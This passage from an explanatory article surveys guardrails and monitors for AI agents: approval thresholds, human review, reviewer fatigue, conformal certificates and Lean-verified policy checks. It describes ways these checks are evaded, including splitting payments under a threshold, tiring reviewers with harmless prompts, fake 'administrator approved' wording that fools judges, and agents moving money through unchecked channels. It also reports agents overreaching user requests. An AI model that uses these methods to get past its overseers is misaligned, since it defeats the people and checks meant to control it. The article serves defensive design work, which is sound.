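*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a simple version for agents that people supervise. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, scrolling a page never does, and a judge model decides whether clicking a button needs approval. Anthropic's auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder from the classifier because version control can usually undo them. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including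 sending secrets outside.

An action's consequences can't always be judged from its type. A command that resets a project folder to its last saved version is harmless if there is no unsaved work, but otherwise it can destroy hours of work. Anthropic now gives the classifier the folder's current status before such commands.

Exempting a whole type of action from checks can also leave violations undetected. In the study that BestHub summarises, auto mode missed 115 violations. The published rates imply that about 51 of these never reached the classifier because the fixed rules had already allowed them. According to the study's abstract, unmonitored file edits were a particular cause of the misses.

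Splitting an action into smaller ones can also get around a threshold that depends on the action's size. In the tests of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment always got around the approval step when there was no limit on the total, and never did when there was one. A separate threshold for small payments therefore still needs a running total like the refund agent's.

*StepGuard* already found many unnecessary blocks on sensitive tools, and stricter thresholds for those tools would add more. If each block goes to a person, as every file upload does in Magentic-UI, routine work can take up much of the reviewer's attention.

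### Sending doubtful actions to a person

A guardrail can use two thresholds instead of one. It allows actions that score above the upper threshold, blocks those below the lower one and sends those in between to a reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a similar policy, in which the agent asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold.

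Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as an unnecessary block, and a review costs a fifth as much as an unnecessary block. If the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected cost when the probability of a violation is between about 0.2% and 80%. Allowing the action has the lowest expected cost below that range, and blocking it does above.

The review band depends heavily on how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer approves every safe action but stops only 13.6% of violations, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Review is then better than allowing an action only if the probability of a violation is above about 1.5%, and better than blocking it only if that probability is below about 0.9%. No probability meets both conditions, so there should be no review band. At these costs, the reviewer has to catch more than about 20% of violations for a band to make sense.

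Review reduces expected loss the most at the break-even probability, here 1%, because allowing and blocking have the same expected loss there. A reviewer with little time should therefore see the actions closest to 1%, while the guardrail blocks the more obviously dangerous ones.

A wide band can also make the reviewer less likely to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a band containing 5% of them would produce 50 prompts a day. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This may be because people look more carefully at less routine decisions, or because plans give them more to disagree with.

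Asking the user for approval less often isn't enough by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent in a study of 113 people without a professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, and another relied on a model's review. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

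The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action, and about 15 points less than the model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. The rules selected prompts by type of consequence, not by the probability of a violation, so the study doesn't test a band around the break-even point.

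Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve every action stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that 7 of Yan's 18 actions were violations, while each session in Anthropic's experiment had only one violating prompt. If reviewers pay more attention when violations are common, a well-chosen band could help by removing most of the harmless prompts.

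Turan simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the guardrail sent only 64% of the actions. The result depends on the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

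In the same model, an attacker can tire the reviewer on purpose. If the guardrail sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, which is 19 above the reviewer's capacity. A malicious action sent next has about a 40% chance of approval. If the guardrail sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to make mistakes.

The reviewer also needs to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

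A stronger model can take the doubtful cases instead. SafeHarbor immediately accepts requests that score low for harm and closely resemble known harmless ones, and a language model judges the rest. Removing this second step cut refusals of harmful requests from 89.2% to 67.6%, but refusals of benign requests only from 9.1% to 6.4%. A model doesn't get tired, but it can lack information that only the user has. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. The user can settle that with one answer, so dangerous actions with unclear consent are good candidates for human review.

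## What the word certified can cover

A guardrail with a well-chosen threshold still misses some violations, so an operator may want a guarantee about what gets through. Ray uses "certified" in two senses, neither of which covers every kind of harm. In the stronger sense, the guardrail gets correct answers to a fixed set of questions about each action, and no sequence of actions it allows breaks the policy. In the weaker sense, the guardrail relies on a judge that makes mistakes, and the certificate caps the average risk.

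### From passed checks to a safe agent

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices from a monthly budget of 20,000 euros. Let h be the budget minus everything paid or scheduled, and let the guardrail allow a payment only if h stays at or above zero. The invariance theorem then covers the whole month, provided h starts at or above zero. But to conclude from "every payment passed the check" that the agent stays safe, the company needs five premises:

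- The guardrail's state includes everything that matters.
- No state with h ≥ 0 is harmful.
- The inequality holds for what payments really do, and not only for what the guardrail predicts.
- In every state, some available action satisfies the condition.
- Every action goes through the check.

The total alone doesn't show which invoices the agent has paid. If a supplier sends the same invoice by email and through its online portal, the agent may pay it twice, and both payments pass the check if they fit within the budget. The best fix is to add the missing facts to the state, here a list of paid invoices. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that takes its facts from the live database and its own log of earlier actions. It never accepts text returned by a tool as evidence, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a note that the customer has already agreed.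 This fix works only for facts in a record the guardrail can trust. If the goods never arrived and nobody recorded that, the guardrail can't take it into account.

Staying within the budget doesn't rule out fraud either. If h is 1,000 and a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for 700 euros, paying it leaves h at 300, well inside the safe set. To block the kinds of fraud it anticipates, the company can add conditions, such as an approved bank account and a matching purchase order, and count a state as safe only if all of them hold.

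In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026), who works for the company Ascendr, uses "computational verification" to mean proving that a stated condition holds, given the inputs. Semantic verification, which Koomullil doesn't attempt, would prove that an output is right about the world. In a pilot with an agent in an isolated file system, machine-checked conditions blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95%. Koomullil traced the misses to incomplete conditions.

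This premise is even harder to defend when the score is learned, because nobody can list what falls on the safe side of the threshold. BarrierSteer therefore disclaims any worst-case guarantee.

Even with the right conditions, a payment may not have the effect the guardrail predicts. Suppose h is 1,000 and the agent pays a dollar invoice worth 980 euros at today's rate. If the bank settles it tomorrow at a rate 3% worse, the payment costs 1,009.40 euros and h ends at −9.40. The company can instead have the guardrail assume a worst case and count foreign invoices at 5% above today's rate. This invoice then counts as 1,029 euros, and the guardrail blocks it. This assumes that rates never move by more than 5% before settlement, which the finance department can check against past data.

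A lost connection causes a similar problem. The agent sends a payment, gets no reply and sends it again, and the bank executes both. Sankar and colleagues record each action before the tool runs and keep the record while the outcome is unknown, so a single-use action can't run twice.

The fourth premise can fail even though the agent can always decline to pay. If h is 0 and the electricity company automatically collects a late fee of 40 euros from the same budget, waiting lowers h to −40, and the agent can't prevent it. The company using the agent can reserve money for known bills at the start of the month and let the agent ask a person to raise the budget, but the guarantee then depends on that person answering in time.

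Even with perfect information, a guardrail can't enforce some policies without also blocking compliant actions. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the guardrail allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks payments, it also stops those that would have been confirmed. Ray proves that a guardrail can enforce a policy without blocking any compliant sequence of actions only if every violation becomes definite at some step. A violation of "confirm within three days" becomes definite when the deadline passes, but by then it's too late to block the payment.

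The last premise fails if the agent has another way to move money. It might call the bank's software from a command line, or change an account number in a spreadsheet that a colleague uses to make payments. The strongest response is to give the bank password only to the guardrail, so that the agent can't use the bank's software directly. The spreadsheet still needs its own check.

An agent can also cause harm through words, for example by assuring an accountant that a false invoice is genuine. Sankar and colleagues' guardrail checks only tool calls. In their customer service and travel tests, attacks that caused harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guardrail, compared with 41.0% without it.

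With these repairs, the company can reasonably claim that the agent never exceeds the budget or pays an unapproved account. It can't claim that the agent never pays an approved supplier for work that was never done. Recognising such an invoice takes judgement, so the guardrail needs a judge model, and the company can get only the weaker kind of certificate.

### A certificate for the miss rate

Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, sets a threshold so that the expected share of missed violations stays at or below a chosen target. Ray applies it to guardrails. Suppose the company wants the judge to miss at most 5% of false invoices on average. The procedure has four steps:

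1. Collect n invoices that experts have labelled as violations, and have the judge score each one.
2. Sort them by safety score, with the highest, and so the most convincing, first.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 5% and round down to get a whole number k.
4. Set the threshold just above the kth score on the list. If k is 0, block everything.

With 199 labelled violations, k is 5% of 200, or 10. The guardrail blocks the tenth invoice on the list and everything below it, so it misses at most the nine invoices above that one.

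The proof is a counting argument. If a new violation resembles the 199 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The guardrail allows it only if it lands in the first ten, which has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of happening. This result doesn't depend on how good the judge is or how its scores are distributed.

With 19 labelled violations, k is 1, so the threshold has to be high enough to block all 19. A new violation gets through only if it scores higher than all of them, and the chance of that is 1 in 20, or 5%. With 18, the same rule would give a chance of 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is over the 5% target. With fewer than 19, the method therefore gives no usable threshold, and the guardrail can meet the target only by blocking everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 violations, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

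The 5% is an average over all the sets of labelled violations that the company might have collected. A particular threshold can miss more than that. If the violations are independent and no two scores are equal, a threshold set from 19 of them has a 13.5% chance of missing more than one violation in ten. With 199, that chance is about 0.4%. An operator who can collect more labelled violations should therefore do so even after reaching the minimum.

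Long tasks require more labelled violations. If a run can contain up to 20 violations and the company wants at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, Ray's simplest method divides the 5% by 20. This gives a target of 0.25% for each action, which takes at least 399 labelled violations. Ray also shows how to calibrate on whole runs. This needs only 19 labelled runs, but the company has to assume that future runs as a whole resemble them.

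The certificate doesn't limit unnecessary blocks, which depend on the judge's error curve. Ray calibrated four versions of the language model Qwen2.5 to a 10% target on a set of 60 labelled tool calls. The table gives averages over 400 random divisions of the set into calibration and test data.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Violations missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
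| 3 billion | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 4% |

All four judges stay within the target on average, but the smallest does so by blocking everything. A guardrail's "certified 10% miss rate" is therefore uninformative unless its rate of unnecessary blocks is also reported.

Ray also tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, using 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Each calibration used half of the 35 goals, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% target, so every judge blocked everything at that target. At a 10% target, the Gemma-2-9B judge missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. Testing each judge at four targets gave 92 cases. The results clearly supported the target in 26 of them. In another 24, the guardrail blocked everything, and in the remaining 42, the miss rate looked low enough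 but there was too little data to confirm it.

### New cases that don't resemble the old ones

The counting argument assumes that a new violation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking with the labelled ones. But miss rates can vary between sets of violations, and those of Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, differed greatly between two tests. On Ray's 60 tool calls, it missed 15% of violations and blocked 9% of safe actions. On AgentDojo, it missed 46% of the injections and blocked 10% of the ordinary requests.

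A company that had tested the filter only on the first set would have expected a third as many misses as it got on the second. Ray attributes the difference to Llama Guard's categories of harmful content, which only partly match violations of an agent's policy. The AgentDojo figure is rough, since 46% of 35 injections is only 16, and the filter received the instructions without the surrounding conversation. Still, the company could not have predicted the difference from the rates of unnecessary blocks, which were nearly equal on the two sets.

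Attackers break the assumption on purpose. Ray calibrated the 3-billion-parameter judge to a 10% target, and it missed 3.7% of ordinary violations. The most effective wording Ray added to make violations look authorised raised the miss rate to 88.9%. In a broader test with a fixed threshold, a short claim that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. The rate fell for two older Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

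The company can allow for a limited attack by calibrating to a stricter target. If rewording can raise the miss rate by at most 3 points, calibrating to 2% keeps the expected rate at or below 5%. But someone has to prove that the 3-point limit holds for every possible wording, and testing attacks only shows how much the known ones raise the rate. If rewording can raise it by 20 points, no calibration can guarantee a target below 20%. Keeping attacker-controlled text away from the judge, as auto mode does with tool outputs, is more promising.

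New tools can break the assumption even without an attacker. Suppose the judge misses 5% of violations with the company's existing payment tools but 40% with a new tool for instant transfers. If one violation in five now uses the new tool, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. The company could send all instant transfers to a person until it has at least 19 labelled violations for the new tool, then calibrate separately for that tool.

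The guardrail can also change which violations occur, because a blocked agent tries something else. Ray ran 389 attacks on a small agent with and without a guardrail. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter judge at a looser setting, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, but the violations that follow a block can differ from those in a calibration set recorded without a guardrail.

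In a larger test of 949 runs, the stricter guardrail cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of tool calls and lowered the share of completed tasks from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a guardrail, it blocked 85% of calls.

### Exact conditions without a threshold

None of these attacks on a judge's score affects the invoice agent's budget check, which adds up amounts and doesn't interpret any text. Sankar and colleagues built their guardrail, LeanGuard, entirely from such checks. They write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, all applicable requirements hold, no rule forbids it and no required information is missing. Rules can also depend on earlier actions, for example by requiring the agent to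 have looked up an order before changing it.

The accompanying theorem proves that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning. If the recorded facts are accurate and every consequential call goes through LeanGuard, the agent can't make a change that the policy forbids. These two conditions correspond to premises of the invoice argument. The proof doesn't establish either condition or show that the policy is the right one.

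Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on simulated retail, airline and telecom customer service. The number of forbidden calls that changed something fell from at least 33 without LeanGuard to zero with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the agent received the reason for each block, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when the agent received only a refusal.

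A language model judge that read the original written policies still flagged 6.5% of the runs with LeanGuard and feedback, compared with 9.7% without a guardrail. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes. Others reflected requirements missing from the Lean policy or cases where the software had wrongly recorded a customer's agreement. A separate model produced those records from the conversation, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

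An exact check can also cause many unnecessary blocks. On DTap, a test with planted instructions, LeanGuard reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The policy allowed agents only to read data, which was too strict for the tasks, and LeanGuard enforced it correctly. In telecom, where the harmless tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. An operator without a threshold to adjust has to change the permissions instead.

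LeanGuard's designers also tried a form of the safety filter that searches for a nearby permitted action to replace a blocked one. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search can change a proposed payment of 70 to 40 and prove that the policy allows it. A separate condition states which changes preserve the user's intention, so the policy's author can rule out a reduced payment when the customer is owed the full sum. In recorded runs, the search repaired 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value. The agents never received these repairs, so the effect on task success is unknown.

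The results of Hong and colleagues also favour exact checks. When agents had the rules only in their instructions, they broke at least one checkable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. With the checks, they broke none, but this follows from the design, because the same code blocks violations and counts them. The stronger evidence is that task completion didn't fall. With GPT-5 as an in-car assistant, it rose from 59% to 72%, probably because a clear error message helped the agent find a permitted alternative.

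Hong and colleagues found that such checks couldn't enforce requirements about the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common-sense judgements such as whether a customer has asked for compensation. A designer can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that software can check. For instance, the software could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but this would also block a customer who writes "I want my money back".

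They classify ShieldAgent as a guardrail without guarantees, although it uses logical rules, because language models retrieve the rules and carry out the checks. Auto mode, by contrast, combines exact fixed rules with an inexact classifier. An operator who claims that a guardrail is certified should therefore say which decisions the certificate covers.

Mistakes in a policy can still be hard to find when the policy is written in formal language. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules and corrected them by hand. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that rise, fall and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether the rules will ever block anything. A program can determine this for spending caps and quotas whose counters only rise. This is a good reason to keep the invoice agent's rules simple.

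### Adding up partial guarantees

Neither exact checks nor calibrated judges cover everything, so some researchers propose combining several guarantees. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care robot that must visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the user's request and the rules. The second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements, partly with control barrier functions. Each layer assumes what the layer before it guarantees.

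If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers' guarantees holds with 99% probability, all three hold together with at least 97% probability. At 95% each, the figure is at least 85%. These bounds hold even if the layers tend to fail together. A more precise figure is the probability that the first guarantee holds, times the probability that the second holds given the first, times the probability that the third holds given the first two.

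Obtaining these probabilities is the hard part. Bensalem and colleagues point out that standard statistical methods don't apply directly because the steps of an agent's run depend on one another. The estimates are also no longer valid once the operator replaces the language model or the agent's environment changes. The framework covers only a single agent. It also sets no limit on unnecessary blocks, so a layer that blocked everything could still be certified.

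The argument for requiring three layers is that the information for each check becomes available at a different time. This supports checking at several moments, but one program could do all the checks. The argument also suits robots better than office software. An invoice agent needs to check the policy and the current state of the accounts, but it has no continuous movement to control.

The sum works because each layer checks something different and all three guarantees have to hold. A second judge that checks the same thing needs a different calculation. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and block 5% of safe actions, and the guardrail blocks whenever either one flags an action. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of violations. Without that assumption, Ray's bounds allow a combined miss rate from 0% to 10%, and unnecessary blocks from 5% to 10%. Two judges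 built on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, so the operator has to measure the combined error rates.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) uses the robotics approach without claiming a proof. It treats a conversation as a path through a set of states, only some of which are acceptable, because a chatbot can drift into an unsuitable role even if no single reply breaks a rule. The paper's system, the Grounded Observer, uses one model to propose a reply and another to check it against separately written constraints. The observer can then reject the reply, request a new one or redirect the conversation. The paper applies the system to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

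Ramnauth and colleagues say that the system gives no absolute formal guarantee, because it can't observe a person's state with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into conditions. The invoice agent's first two premises therefore fail here, and a better database wouldn't make them true.
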